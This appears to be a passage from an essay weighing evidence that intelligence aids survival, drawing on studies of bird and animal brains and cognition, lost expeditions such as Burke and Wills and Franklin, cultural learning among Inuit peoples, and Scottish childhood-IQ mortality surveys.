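Smeele, Conde and colleagues (2022), in *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots*, used zoo records of 133,818 parrots to test whether parrots with relatively large brains live longer because their brains help them survive (the cognitive buffer hypothesis) or because they develop slowly. If slow development were responsible, relative brain size should stop predicting life expectancy once the analysis includes development time and clutch size. The estimated effect of relative brain size fell only slightly, from 0.22 to 0.18, which favours the cognitive buffer hypothesis.

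However, a parrot in a zoo has regular meals and no hawks to avoid, so cleverness is unlikely to be what keeps it alive. Smeele and colleagues used zoo records to exclude outside dangers and measure how fast each species ages. The cognitive buffer hypothesis can explain the result only if clever parrots in the wild died less often from hunger and predators, and selection then favoured bodies that aged more slowly. The study is consistent with that history, but it does not show any parrot surviving by solving a problem.

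### Two ways to survive a northern winter

The hypothesis also predicts that large brains will be common where conditions vary a lot. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, tested this in 1,217 bird species, using satellite images to measure how much plant growth and snow cover changed across each species' range. Birds that stay all year in more variable places tended to have relatively larger brains. The effect accounted for only 4% of the variation in brain size overall, but 44% among owls. The order that includes grouse and pheasants was a clear exception.

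Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, examined 1,280 bird species that do not migrate. In most of the world, medium-sized brains were the most common and very large or small ones were rare. In the far north, where winters are harsh and temperatures unpredictable, both large and small brains were unusually common and medium-sized brains were almost absent.

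They conclude that birds have two strategies for living there all year. The more common one fits the cognitive buffer hypothesis. Large-brained birds eat nutritious food and have relatively few young, and many survive the winter by storing food, foraging in groups or switching between ways of feeding. Small-brained birds such as grouse rely on endurance instead. They eat buds, twigs and conifer needles, which remain easy to find under heavy snow. Their large bodies lose heat slowly, and they have enough young to replace the birds that die in a bad winter.

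A bird cannot easily combine a large brain with a diet of twigs and conifer needles. Digesting twigs takes a large gut, which uses energy that a large brain would also need, and large-brained young need long care from their parents. A medium-sized brain may therefore give a bird too little flexibility to find good food in winter, yet still be too large for a bird that lives on conifer needles. Migratory birds that breed in the same regions do not show the split between large and small brains, which suggests that surviving the winter there produces the split.

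This narrows the cognitive buffer hypothesis without refuting it. Flexible behaviour is one way to cope with a changing environment, but a bird can also cope by needing little and breeding quickly. A grouse that survives the winter has passed the same test as a bird that survived by remembering where it had stored its food. The test was hard for both, so a harder survival test is not necessarily a better test of intelligence.

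### Large brains before or after the move

According to Birding Wire, an earlier study by Fristoe and colleagues found that large brains gave birds an advantage in variable habitats but had often evolved in stable ones, before the birds moved. If this is right, it is good evidence for a broad ability, because the brains helped in conditions that had not shaped them. If the brains grew larger only after the birds arrived, they may be part of the birds' fit to their new home, like thicker feathers. Sayol and colleagues found their data consistent with the second account but could not rule out the first.

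Islands make it easier to work out whether larger brains evolved before or after birds colonised a new habitat. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* (Sayol, Downing and colleagues, 2018) compared 110 bird species that live only on oceanic islands with 1,821 others. The island species had relatively larger brains, even when compared with their closest mainland relatives. The researchers then used the birds' family tree to estimate the brain sizes of their ancestors. The ancestors that colonised islands did not have detectably larger brains than those that stayed on the mainland, so most of the difference seems to have evolved on the islands.

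This appears to conflict with the studies of introduced birds, in which larger brains evolved before the birds arrived and helped them survive. But a bird that people bring to an island only has to survive there, while a wild bird has to cross the sea first. Frequent colonisers include pigeons and rails, which have small brains, as well as crows and parrots, which have large ones. The ability to cross the sea may determine which birds arrive, and this may hide any advantage that large brains give them afterwards.

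Jønsson, Fabre and Irestedt (2012), in *Brains, tools, innovation and biogeography in crows and ravens*, likewise found no relation between brain size and living on islands (*P* = 0.46). This is weak evidence against the cognitive buffer hypothesis because they studied only crows and ravens, whose brains are all about equally large for their bodies. With so little variation in relative brain size, an effect would be hard to detect. Jønsson and colleagues suggest that the ancestor of all crows already had a large brain, and that every species inherited the potential to cope with new places.

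Animals on islands do not always evolve larger brains. The extinct dwarf hippopotamuses of Madagascar had smaller brains for their bodies than mainland hippopotamuses, perhaps because food was poor. Gavriilidi, De Meester and colleagues (2022) list this case in their review, *How to behave when marooned*, and call the evidence on island animals' cognitive abilities "highly circumstantial and very mixed".

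### Testing individuals and following them

Species differ in so many ways that no comparison between them can control for every difference. Members of one species have much the same body and diet, so comparing them leaves fewer differences to control for. Researchers can also test each animal's intelligence directly, instead of relying on brain size, and then see which animals live longest.

In *The quick are the dead* (2018), Madden, Langley and colleagues tested 154 pheasant chicks. Each chick first learned which of two places or colours led to food. The researchers then switched the food to the other option, and the chick had to learn to choose that one instead. Psychologists call this *reversal learning* and often use it to measure flexibility. After the tests, the researchers released the birds into the wild.

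Among pheasants raised in captivity and then moved to an unfamiliar environment, those slower to learn a reversed rule were more likely to be alive at four months old. Under the cognitive buffer hypothesis, flexibility should help in such an environment. Learning the first rule quickly was associated with better survival among heavy chicks but worse survival among light ones. The slow reversal learners had also explored less as young chicks, so caution may have kept them alive.

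An invented example shows how slowness could help a pheasant. Suppose a feeder is filled with grain every morning, but on one day in ten other birds empty it before the pheasant arrives. A quick bird goes looking for another feeder after one empty visit, while a slow bird does so only after three in a row. Over 100 days the quick bird leaves about ten times, and the slow bird will probably never leave. If a bird has a 2% risk of being killed by a fox on each search, the quick bird has about an 82% chance of surviving (0.98¹⁰) and the slow bird a chance of over 99%. If a gamekeeper moved the feeder every week instead, the slow bird would go hungry for two extra days each time, and the quick bird could do better.

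Mountain chickadees, small birds of western North America, store thousands of seeds for the winter. In *Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees*, Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2024) tested the spatial memory of 227 wild birds with a set of electronic feeders. The feeders recognised each bird by a tag on its leg, and only one of them would open for it. Birds that visited fewer wrong feeders before going to their own, which indicated better spatial memory, lived longer.

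The test measured much the same skill that chickadees need to find their stored seeds, so it is unsurprising that good performers lived longer. The result is only weak evidence about how well they would do at anything else. The skill may be an adaptive specialisation, as with Clark's nutcracker. Good memory may also be a sign of good health, and the healthier birds might have lived longer even if they had not needed to remember where their seeds were.

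*Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports tests of 143 mice on a wider range of abilities: attention, problem-solving, learning, reversal learning and self-control. Mice with better problem-solving and self-control survived longer. Males that were good at reversal learning were also more likely to survive, the opposite of the result in pheasants. A combined score for general intelligence did not predict survival.

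### Breeding for learning and for large brains

Breeding experiments are better at establishing causes, because researchers decide which trait to change. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies to learn well, and the larvae of these flies did badly in competition for yeast. In *Learning ability and longevity* (2008), Burger, Kolss and colleagues found that flies bred for better learning also had lives about 15% shorter than those of ordinary flies. They then tested flies bred for long life, which were almost 40% worse at learning when young. Since the trade-off appeared in both directions, it is unlikely to be an accident of one breeding line.

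Using an ability can also harm an animal. In *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2005) trained flies in a way that produces long-term memory, then kept them without water. These flies died sooner than flies whose training had produced a less durable kind of memory. But flies in a laboratory bottle have little opportunity to benefit from what they have learned, so these experiments measure the harms of learning better than the benefits.

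In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) put guppies bred for large or small brains into artificial streams with a predatory fish. Over five months, large-brained females had 13.5% higher survival than small-brained ones, but brain size made no detectable difference among males. The researchers suggest that large-brained males were also more colourful, which would have made them easier for the predator to see and cancelled any advantage from their brains.

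### Average effects and single cases

Species with larger brains for their body size probably survive better in new places on average, since this pattern appears in birds and mammals and in most regions for amphibians and reptiles. An average across studies of individual animals would mean much less. Combining the chickadees' memory for places with the pheasants' reversal learning would mix different abilities and environments, and the result would depend on which animals researchers happened to study. Studies that find no relation may also be less likely to be published.

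Even a reliable average is weak evidence about any one animal. Suppose 60% of the long-lived members of a species are above average in some ability, compared with 50% of the species as a whole. Learning that an animal has lived long then raises the chance that it is above average only from 50% to 60%. The inference also depends on the ability. An old chickadee probably has a good memory for places, but a young pheasant that has survived is probably not quick to change its mind.

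## Lost expeditions and the knowledge of local people

Comparing members of one species has the same advantage when they are people. When explorers starve in a place where other people are raising children, both groups face the same weather and prey. The most obvious difference between them is what each group has learned.

These cases resemble the mathematician's winter in the forest, but they are better tests because the explorers had months or years to learn and can be compared with other humans who did well in the same place.

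### Burke and Wills at Cooper's Creek

In 1860 Robert O'Hara Burke led an expedition out of Melbourne to cross Australia from south to north. He left some of his men at a depot on Cooper's Creek, in the dry interior, and went on towards the north coast with William John Wills, John King and Charles Gray. Gray died on the way back. The other three reached the depot on 21 April 1861, exhausted and starving, and found that the men there had left that same day. Only a few basic rations remained, according to "The Dig Tree" in *Bush Tucker*.

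Burke decided to head for Mount Hopeless, in South Australia. According to Andrew Jackson's 1863 account, the three men killed their last two camels, ran short of water and had to turn back to the creek. The Yandruwandha, the Aboriginal people who lived there, gave them fish and cakes made from *nardoo*, a fern that looks like clover. Its edible parts are the sporocarps, the hard cases that hold its spores. The explorers learned to gather and pound these themselves.

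They learned little more, partly because of how Burke behaved. According to State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides*, he disliked depending on people he considered inferior and rudely refused gifts of food. A fire then destroyed nearly everything in the explorers' shelter, according to Burke & Wills Web, an archive of the expedition's records. The explorers tried to stay near the Yandruwandha, who moved camp regularly, but often found their camps deserted.

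Nardoo became their main food. Wills wrote that starving on it was "by no means unpleasant, but for the weakness one feels". Nardoo satisfied his appetite, but he could hardly move. He and Burke died around the end of June.

King went looking for the Yandruwandha and found them. He later testified that they "appeared to feel great compassion for me" and gave him plenty to eat. He lived with them until a relief party arrived in September.

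### What the explorers did not know about nardoo

Eating nardoo may have killed Burke and Wills by giving them beriberi, a disease caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1) that can damage the nerves and the heart. *Dispatches from Fern Frontier* (2006) describes this explanation, which nutritionists had proposed about ten years earlier. Before that, people had long assumed that the men died because nardoo contains too little nourishment. Nardoo sporocarps contain a lot of thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys thiamine. The nutritionists found a typical progression of beriberi symptoms in the explorers' journals, and King's permanent nerve damage in both legs also fits.

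The Yandruwandha regularly ate the same plant, nardoo, without coming to harm. There are several explanations, which could all be true. State Library Victoria says that nardoo is poisonous unless the cook soaks it in water. The Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens write in *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* that the local method removes only part of the danger, and that the Yandruwandha also got vitamins from a very varied diet. According to The Dig Tree, people must eat nardoo with protein.

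The cause of death is uncertain too. The National Museum of Australia, in *Burke and Wills*, attributes the deaths to malnutrition made worse by beriberi. A diagnosis based on diaries can't reliably distinguish beriberi from hunger and exhaustion, which also cause weakness, and Wills himself blamed cold and starvation. The expedition is famous, but Phoenix (2017), in *More like a picnic party*, finds that amateur historians wrote most of the books about it and that few writers had thoroughly examined the original documents.

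This dispute has little bearing on what survival shows. Whether the explorers needed to soak their nardoo, eat it with more fish or eat less of it, the Yandruwandha knew what to do and the explorers did not. The argument would fail only if crossing the continent had ruined the men's health so badly that no diet could have saved them. King's recovery on Yandruwandha food after the same crossing is evidence against this. However, he was the youngest of the three and was still strong enough to look for help when the others were not, so his strength may partly explain his survival.

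The mistake was also hard to detect by reasoning. Thiamine deficiency takes weeks to develop, nardoo relieved the men's hunger in the meantime, and nobody in 1861 knew that vitamins existed. The explorers' best chance was to notice that the Yandruwandha were healthy and copy everything they did with nardoo, including any steps that seemed pointless.

### Franklin, Amundsen and the Netsilik

Sir John Franklin left Britain in 1845 to look for the Northwest Passage, the sea route round the north of America. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) call his expedition the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration. It had two ships, an extensive library and enough food for three years. In 1846 ice trapped the ships near King William Island, in what is now northern Canada.

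The first news of the crew's fate came in 1854 from the explorer John Rae, who had collected Inuit testimony that the last survivors resorted to cannibalism. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Shipwrecks From John Franklin's Doomed Arctic Expedition* reports that searchers found the only known written record of the disaster in 1859, in a pile of stones on the island. According to this note, 24 men, including Franklin, had died by April 1848, and the other 105 had abandoned the ships to escape on foot. None of the 105 survived. Boyd and colleagues attribute the deaths to starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from tinned food.

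King William Island was in the middle of the territory of the Netsilik, an Inuit people who have lived there for almost a thousand years. The name of the island's main harbour, Uqsuqtuuq, means "lots of fat".

The Netsilik way of hunting seals in winter shows how much the sailors would have had to learn. Seals keep several breathing holes open in the sea ice. Hunters choose holes under snow, because on bare ice the seals would hear their footsteps. They work as a team to watch as many holes as they can. At each hole, a hunter breaks the icy cover and smells the inside to check that a seal still uses it. He feels the shape of the hole with a curved piece of antler to plan his thrust. He then covers most of the opening with snow, places a bit of down over the remaining gap and waits in the dark, sometimes for hours. When the down moves, he strikes with a harpoon whose detachable head is tied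 to a line, then holds the line until the seal tires.

A starving sailor who knew there were seals under the ice could still miss several of these steps. He would also need clothes warm enough to stand still in at −30 °C. The best parkas came from caribou killed in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness. Women sewed waterproof boots with bone needles that made holes narrower than the thread.

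The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen arrived on the island in 1903 with six companions and stayed for two winters. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. All seven men survived both winters, and the expedition later completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

No detailed records from Franklin's expedition survive, so there is no direct evidence of what his men thought or tried (Cavell, 2009). We therefore don't know whether they died because they were too proud to learn from the Inuit. *Contact Zone* (Canadian Mysteries) reports that European explorers of the time often considered the Inuit primitive and at first made little effort to study how they lived. But *Going native in the north* (Cavell, 2009), which examines British newspapers and magazines from the years of the search, reports that most of the magazine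 writers in the early 1850s believed the crew had adopted the Inuit way of life to survive, and saw nothing shameful in it.

This removes the main reason for assuming that the crew refused to learn, but it does not show that they tried, because journalists in London may have had different attitudes from naval officers in the Arctic. If the crew tried for two years and failed, the case shows that these skills are very hard to learn, but if they never tried, it shows only that they did not already have them.

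The crew had some contact with Inuit. *Taissumani, June 21*, in Nunatsiaq News, describes two accounts of meetings between Netsilik and Franklin's men, one of them about a party out hunting seals. The explorer Knud Rasmussen collected both accounts about 70 years after the meetings. Francis Crozier, who led the crew after Franklin's death, had also met Inuit on an earlier voyage, according to Parks Canada's *Who's who in the Franklin expedition*. But brief meetings would not have been enough for the crew to learn how Inuit hunted.

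### One species and one place

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich call such cases "the lost European explorer experiment". Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* brought the argument to a wider audience. *Cultural Evolution* (2015), a handbook chapter, adds that these explorers typically could not hunt, find water or make fire in places where foragers did so every day. The argument runs as follows:

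1. The explorers were as intelligent as the local people.
2. Both groups lived in the same place.
3. The explorers had strong reasons to learn and enough time to do so.
4. The local people lived well there, while the explorers died or suffered terribly.
5. Intelligence alone is therefore not enough to survive there, and people also need knowledge that has accumulated over generations.

This comparison isolates adaptedness because the people differ in what they know, while their ability and the place are roughly the same. It is a rough historical version of the test with two mathematicians, one of whom lives with foragers for a year before the winter.

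For the same reason, the comparison can't show that general intelligence adds nothing. If a farmer sows the same seed in two fields and waters only one, the harvest shows how much water matters, but not whether good seed does. To measure what intelligence adds, a researcher would need to compare people who have the same knowledge but different abilities, or compare humans with another species that had the same opportunity to learn, such as a capuchin monkey, which could have spent two winters with the Netsilik without learning to sew a parka.

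Boyd and colleagues argue that no individual is nearly clever enough to work out everything needed to live in even one habitat. They still accept that flexible thinking is important and that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and at reasoning about causes.

The assumption of equal ability is reasonable at the start of each expedition but less so at the end. Lead poisoning and severe hunger impair thinking, and a lack of thiamine can too. If the explorers' tinned food or nardoo impaired their thinking, they became worse at solving problems when they most needed to solve them. Some of their failures may therefore reflect illness rather than the limits of what healthy newcomers could learn.

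### A people that lost its own knowledge

Boyd and colleagues offer a second kind of evidence that avoids several of these problems. In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland and killed many of the older people, who knew most about making tools. By custom, the survivors buried the dead with their possessions, so they had few tools to copy. The group no longer had kayaks, bows and arrows, or the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing.

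The survivors could not hunt caribou and could hunt seals for only part of the year. They caught few fish, although the local streams were full of them. They remembered that the missing tools had existed but could not work out how to make them. They went without the tools for about 40 years, until a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived around 1862 and taught them how. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their population, which had been shrinking, began to grow.

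These people knew the place, had decades to solve the problem, and knew that a solution existed, which explorers often do not. The case is therefore better evidence than Franklin's that some useful tools are too hard for a small group to reinvent. But it is only one case, and an epidemic that killed the toolmakers may also have left too few adults to spare time for experiments. A larger group of equally clever people might have succeeded.

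### Reasoning as the source of the knowledge

In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), published a year before *The cultural niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker defends the view that the later paper argues against. He accepts that the Inuit depended on parkas, kayaks and harpoons much more than on any inherited changes to their bodies, but he takes these tools as evidence of human reasoning. Animals and plants have defences that change only as fast as they evolve, while people can defeat those defences within a lifetime by forming a mental model of how something works and using it to design a trap, a weapon or a way to remove a poison. Pinker and other supporters of this view accept that people also learn from one another, which saves each person from rediscovering everything.

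On this account, Burke's ignorance of how to prepare nardoo does not count against intelligence, because somebody first had to work out the method. The explorers lacked the results of that reasoning.

Pinker's best example is how the Yanomamö of the Amazon rainforest hunt armadillos. The hunters identify an occupied burrow by the cloud of insects at its entrance, fill it with smoke from pieces of old termite nest, and seal any other exits that smoke comes out of. Then they listen at the ground for the armadillo and dig. Once, after they had dug several holes without success, one man tried a method that would work on other burrows too. He tied a knot in a long vine and twirled it down the burrow while the others listened for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at the first attempt.

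Pinker notes that the hunters had inherited some of this knowledge and improvised the rest. The man with the vine improved a method that was already nearly complete, so the example shows that people can reason well about a familiar problem, but gives little idea of how a newcomer to the forest would do.

Boyd and colleagues also object to the idea that copying helps mainly because it takes less effort than finding things out. Suppose a good hunting method yields 10 units of food and discovering it uses up 4, so someone who discovers it alone gains 6. Imitators avoid that loss of 4, so imitation spreads. But as it spreads, more people copy other imitators, and more of them end up with a method that no longer suits local conditions. When only 60% of imitators get a method that works, they also gain 6 on average. Imitation then stops spreading, and everyone is as well off as if nobody had ever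 imitated.

Copying can therefore make a population better adapted only if it also improves what there is to copy. Boyd and colleagues suggest this happens when people copy selectively. They can rely on their own judgement when the evidence is clear and copy others when it isn't. They can make small improvements to a bow that already works, which is much easier than designing one from nothing. They can also combine the best features of several successful hunters' bows without understanding why those features help.

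The two sides disagree most clearly about how well people need to understand their own methods. Boyd and colleagues cite food taboos in Fiji that protect pregnant women from poisonous fish. The women share the taboos but explain them quite differently, which suggests that they learned the rules without the reasons. Similarly, the Yandruwandha could prepare nardoo safely before anyone knew about thiamine.

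This is good evidence that people can use a method without understanding it, but weaker evidence that nobody understood it when it began. Few people can explain how a microwave oven works, but engineers reasoned a great deal to design it. Whoever first prepared nardoo safely could have noticed that people who soaked it stayed healthier, even without knowing why.

Boyd and colleagues describe one invention whose history is better known, the kayak rudder. When guns reached West Greenland, hunters could not fire them from kayaks, because a kayak drifted off course as soon as they stopped paddling. In 1824 a respected hunter called Jens Reimer tried to steady his kayak by trailing a line behind it, which failed. He then attached a wooden plate to the stern, in imitation of a ship's rudder, but that did not work well either. Younger hunters copied him but were ashamed of their crude rudders and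 hid them below the waterline, where they happened to keep the kayaks straight. Over the next 50 years, other hunters improved the design in small steps.

Reimer identified the problem, borrowed an idea from another kind of boat and tested it, which is the kind of reasoning Pinker describes. But the design succeeded only because of an accident and then decades of copying. Both processes seem to have been necessary. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* describes culture similarly, as fairly weak individual intelligence that, applied by many people over many generations, produces better solutions than any single genius could.

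Other work suggests that learning from others requires some individual ability first. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* finds that such learning does not take hold reliably in populations whose members know too little, because they have nothing reliable to pass on. If this is right, culture can add to individual intelligence but cannot wholly replace it.

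### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Historians write more about disasters than about parties that got lost, found food and came home, so a collection of famous expeditions will make newcomers look less capable than they are. Measuring how often people survive without local knowledge would require a list of every stranded party, which Boyd and colleagues do not have. Their examples still refute the claim that intelligence is always enough for survival, since a single failure by able and motivated people does that, but they do not show that it is rarely enough.

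Franklin's party was probably also too large to live off the land. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one seal feeds ten men for a day and that hunters can catch 100 seals a month within walking distance. Amundsen's party of seven would have needed only 21 seals a month, but Franklin's 105 survivors would have needed about 315, and would have starved even with all the skills of the Netsilik. Boyd and colleagues call the island rich in animals, yet they also describe the region as unproductive even by Arctic standards and note that Inuit groups there were small. The Netsilik themselves had a famine year in 1959, according to the magazine Up Here, although they hunted over a huge territory.

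The size of Franklin's crew weakens the contrast with Amundsen but does not remove it. His men could in principle have split into small groups and spread out, as the Netsilik did, but knowing when to do so takes local knowledge, and small groups of men who could not yet hunt would still have starved.

Disease and bad decisions also killed people. Franklin's expedition lost 24 men before the rest abandoned the ships. In Australia, a different route or a few more hours' wait at the depot might have saved Burke and Wills, however little they knew about nardoo. Welch, a member of the relief party, complained in *The Tragedy of Cooper's Creek* that after the disaster everybody seemed to consider it a duty to publish an opinion on the mistakes that led to it. His complaint is fair, because a decision that looks foolish in hindsight may have been a reasonable gamble at the time. A death that followed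 from such a decision is poor evidence of either low intelligence or missing knowledge.

### Ada Blackjack on Wrangel Island

Some people have survived with much less local knowledge than the Netsilik had. In 1921 Ada Blackjack, an Iñupiat woman from Alaska, joined four young men on an expedition to Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, as the seamstress. Food ran short, and in January 1923 three of the men set out across the sea ice to get help and disappeared. Blackjack looked after the fourth, Lorne Knight, who had scurvy, until he died in June. She then lived alone until a ship arrived in August.

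Blackjack had grown up in Nome, where missionaries taught her to read, cook and sew, and she did not know how to hunt or live off the land. On the island, she taught herself to trap foxes and shoot birds and seals, which is evidence of adaptability.

But she could already sew fur clothing, which Franklin's sailors could not. She had the expedition's rifles, ammunition and traps, and she had lived for more than a year beside men who used them. In her last two months, which were in summer, she had only herself to feed. Her case fits the view in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* that learning is rarely purely social or purely individual, and that trial and error works best when other people have already provided a framework.

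Blackjack's survival does not show that she was more intelligent than the three men who disappeared. One of them, Fred Maurer, had survived a shipwreck and months on the same island in 1914. He knew the place better than she did, but he took the risk of crossing the ice. People also remember Blackjack because her story ended well, so generalising from her would be as misleading as generalising from Franklin.

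### One person or a whole population

No single Netsilik hunter invented the harpoon, the snow house and the parka. A Netsilik child who grew up in London and joined Franklin's crew would probably have starved with the others. A hunter and a sailor on the same ice each depend on what their own population has taught them, so the hunter's survival and the sailor's death mostly reflect how well each population's knowledge fits the Arctic.

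It may help to distinguish solving new problems alone from learning what others have already worked out. Humans are far better than other animals at learning from others, as the comparison of young children with apes also suggests. It is harder to say how much better they are at solving problems alone, because almost anything a person does draws on earlier teaching. Even if the mathematician invents a new snare, she uses knots and numbers that others taught her.

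Testing someone who had never learned from anybody would not solve this. A child who grew up without people would not develop normally, so comparing that child with a bear raised by its mother would favour the bear. A bear raised in a human nursery would be at a similar disadvantage.

Tools are not a reliable sign of individual intelligence either. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich point out in *The cultural evolution of technology* that, until recently, human artefacts were not obviously more complex than some made by animals with limited cognitive abilities and no cultural learning. In their view, humans differ in how quickly their culture produces tools that suit a new place. An animal that builds by instinct may need thousands of generations to change its design, while West Greenland's hunters changed their kayaks within a lifetime.

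A population's competence also depends on how its members are connected. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) links the growth of human culture to the social life of foragers, who move between camps and cooperate with people outside their families. Someone who learns a better way to make a bow in one camp can teach it in another. The Polar Inuit had no neighbours to learn from for 40 years. Their competence as a population fell in the 1820s and rose again in the 1860s, though there is no reason to think that the intelligence of individuals changed.

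Learning from others is still an ability, and excluding it from intelligence would be arbitrary. Amundsen had to recognise that the Netsilik knew things he did not, understand what they showed him and practise until he could do it himself. In Wang's terms, his *C* rose steeply over two winters, but a survival test at the end would not have distinguished him from a man born on the island.

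## Test scores and survival in human populations

In the cases of the lost expeditions, the people compared had roughly equal ability but knew different things. Researchers in Scotland instead compared people who grew up in the same country in the same years but had different intelligence test scores, to see who lived longer. In peacetime, people with higher scores lived longer on average. Among soldiers in the Second World War, however, those who died had scored slightly higher as children than those who survived.

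### The Scottish surveys

On 1 June 1932, schools across Scotland gave the same test to about 95% of children born in 1921, according to Lothian Birth Cohorts' *The Scottish Mental Survey of 1932*. The test had 71 questions, including some on verbal, numerical and spatial reasoning. Researchers convert the results to an IQ scale, on which the average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

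In *Longitudinal cohort study of childhood IQ and survival up to age 76*, Whalley and Deary (2001) looked for the 2,792 children who had taken the test in Aberdeen. They traced 2,230 of them (80%) by searching death registers, marriage registers and lists of doctors' patients. Someone who had scored 15 points lower than another person was only 79% as likely to be alive at the start of 1997, and someone who had scored 30 points lower was only 63% as likely. The people they couldn't trace could change this result, but their average score was similar to that of the people still alive, so they probably don't include many clever people who died young.

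Scotland repeated the survey in 1947 with 70,805 children born in 1936. Čukić, Brett and colleagues (2017), in *Childhood IQ and survival to 79*, followed 66,616 of them. Each extra 15 points was associated with about a 20% lower risk of death at any given age. The relation held across the whole range of scores, not only among very low scorers. About 65% of the highest-scoring fifth reached 79, compared with about 45% of the lowest-scoring fifth. Other populations show a similar pattern. *Adverse Childhood Experiences, Neurocognitive Functions, and Long-Term Mortality Risk* cites an analysis of 16 long-term studies in which 15 extra points in childhood were associated with a 21% lower risk of death.

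Calvin, Batty and colleagues used the same survey to study causes of death in a sample of 65,765 people in *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death* (2017). They adjusted for sex and exact age at the test.

| Cause of death | Reduction in risk for each extra 15 points |
|---|---|
| Respiratory disease | 28% |
| Coronary heart disease | 25% |
| Lung cancer | 25% |
| Stroke | 24% |
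| Injury | 19% |
| All smoking-related cancers | 18% |
| Dementia | 16% |
| Suicide | 13% |
| Cancers unrelated to smoking | 4% |

The last two figures are uncertain enough that the true reduction could be zero.

### Why high scorers might live longer

The difference between the two groups of cancers suggests that health behaviour is part of the explanation. People with higher scores are less likely to smoke and more likely to give up if they do. The 1947 survey did not record smoking, so Calvin and colleagues used another Scottish sample that did. Allowing for smoking halved the link between test scores and lung cancer, but reduced the link with most other causes of death by only 12–27%. Smoking may contribute more than this, because a single question about it in middle age misses much of a person's smoking history.

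High scorers also tended to get safer work. Many working-class men of this generation started out in mining or shipbuilding, and many women in factories or as cleaners. Dust and fumes could help explain why respiratory disease is most strongly related to test scores. Whalley and Deary suggest that women may have benefited indirectly, by marrying men with safer jobs.

A third possibility is *social class*. If richer families gave their children better schooling and better food, those children could score higher and live longer even if intelligence had no effect on survival. Whalley and Deary allowed for overcrowding in the area around each child's school, and the relation between scores and survival hardly changed. But overcrowding is a crude measure of class here, because every child at a school gets the same figure, taken from a census district averaging about 14,000 people. *Intelligence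 and all-cause mortality in the 6-Day Sample* warns that substitutes of this kind can leave some of the influence of class undetected.

Calvin and colleagues had better information on 4,031 people, including the father's job, crowding in the home and absence from school. Adjusting for these factors reduced the links between test scores and death by 7% to 26%, so childhood class seems to explain a small part of the relation.

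Adult class is harder to interpret because intelligence can affect it. The link between test scores and survival also shrinks when researchers adjust for adult class, but this doesn't show that intelligence was irrelevant. If a girl's intelligence gets her an office job that adds three years to her life, a researcher who compares her only with other office workers will miss those three years.

The remaining explanation is a *common bodily cause*, which researchers call system integrity. A well-functioning body may have both an efficient brain and a healthy heart, or poor nutrition or illness before the age of 11 may have damaged both. In either case, a high score would be a sign of good health, as a good memory may be in chickadees, and the ability it measures would not itself prolong life.

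Some evidence supports this. *Reaction times match IQ for major causes of mortality* reports that how quickly people react to a signal predicts deaths from major causes about as well as IQ does, although reacting quickly requires no knowledge of how to stay healthy. But reaction time also depends on the brain, and Čukić and colleagues note that a less mental measure would make a better test. They also cite a twin study that estimated that genes account for as much as 85–95% of the link between intelligence and lifespan. This estimate doesn't settle the matter either, because a gene that helped people to learn could lengthen their lives by making them less likely to smoke, and the study would still count the effect as genetic.

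All four explanations may be partly right, but they have different implications for survival tests because only some of them involve a person using intelligence to stay alive. Someone who stops smoking after reading about its dangers has solved a problem, at least with help, while someone born with strong arteries may live longer without having solved one.

### Scottish men in the war

The children tested in 1932 turned 18 in 1939. In Aberdeen, the survival of high-scoring men dropped suddenly during the war and did not overtake that of low-scoring men again until later in life. Whalley and Deary could not tell whether the same happened outside Aberdeen.

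In *Childhood IQ and in-service mortality in Scottish Army personnel*, Corley, Crang and Deary (2009) matched 491 soldiers from across Scotland who died in the Second World War to the Scottish Mental Survey of 1932. The 470 who had a test score had an average IQ of 100.8, compared with 97.4 for soldiers who survived. If scores were normally distributed in both groups, a soldier who scored 15 points higher had roughly 25% higher odds of dying. In peacetime, a score 15 points higher was associated with a lower risk of death.

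The soldiers who died probably had a higher average IQ than the survivors because the Army gave different men different jobs, not because intelligence itself put them at greater risk. According to the news report *Study Ties High IQ to High KIA Rate* (2008), low-ranking soldiers made up 60% of the deaths and had an average IQ of 95.3. Non-commissioned officers, such as sergeants, made up about 20% and averaged 106.7, while officers made up about 7% and averaged 121.9. The low-ranking soldiers who died had scored lower on average than the survivors, so the higher ranks raised the average of the dead.

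An invented example shows how rank alone could produce such a result. Suppose an army has 900 privates with an average IQ of 95 and 100 officers with an average of 120. Within each rank, IQ makes no difference to a man's chance of dying, but 5% of privates and 10% of officers are killed. The dead are then 45 privates and 10 officers, with an average IQ of 99.5, while the survivors average 97.4. The dead have the higher average because intelligence affected which men became officers, even though it had no effect on how well anyone coped with danger.

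Researchers would have to compare the dead with survivors of the same rank to find out whether this happened. Deary, who led the research, suggested that the front line needed more skilled men as warfare became more technical. According to Softpedia, he also wondered whether intelligent soldiers were slightly keener to do the job well and so ended up in more danger. If so, intelligent men could have died more often even within one rank.

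Selection also affected who was in the Army. Men from the 1932 survey who do not appear in the Army's records had an average IQ of 100.5, almost the same as the soldiers who died, while the surviving soldiers were below average. Some of the men outside the Army presumably served in the navy or the air force, where many also died, and Corley and colleagues recommend studying the records of those services next. For now, the finding applies only to the Army.

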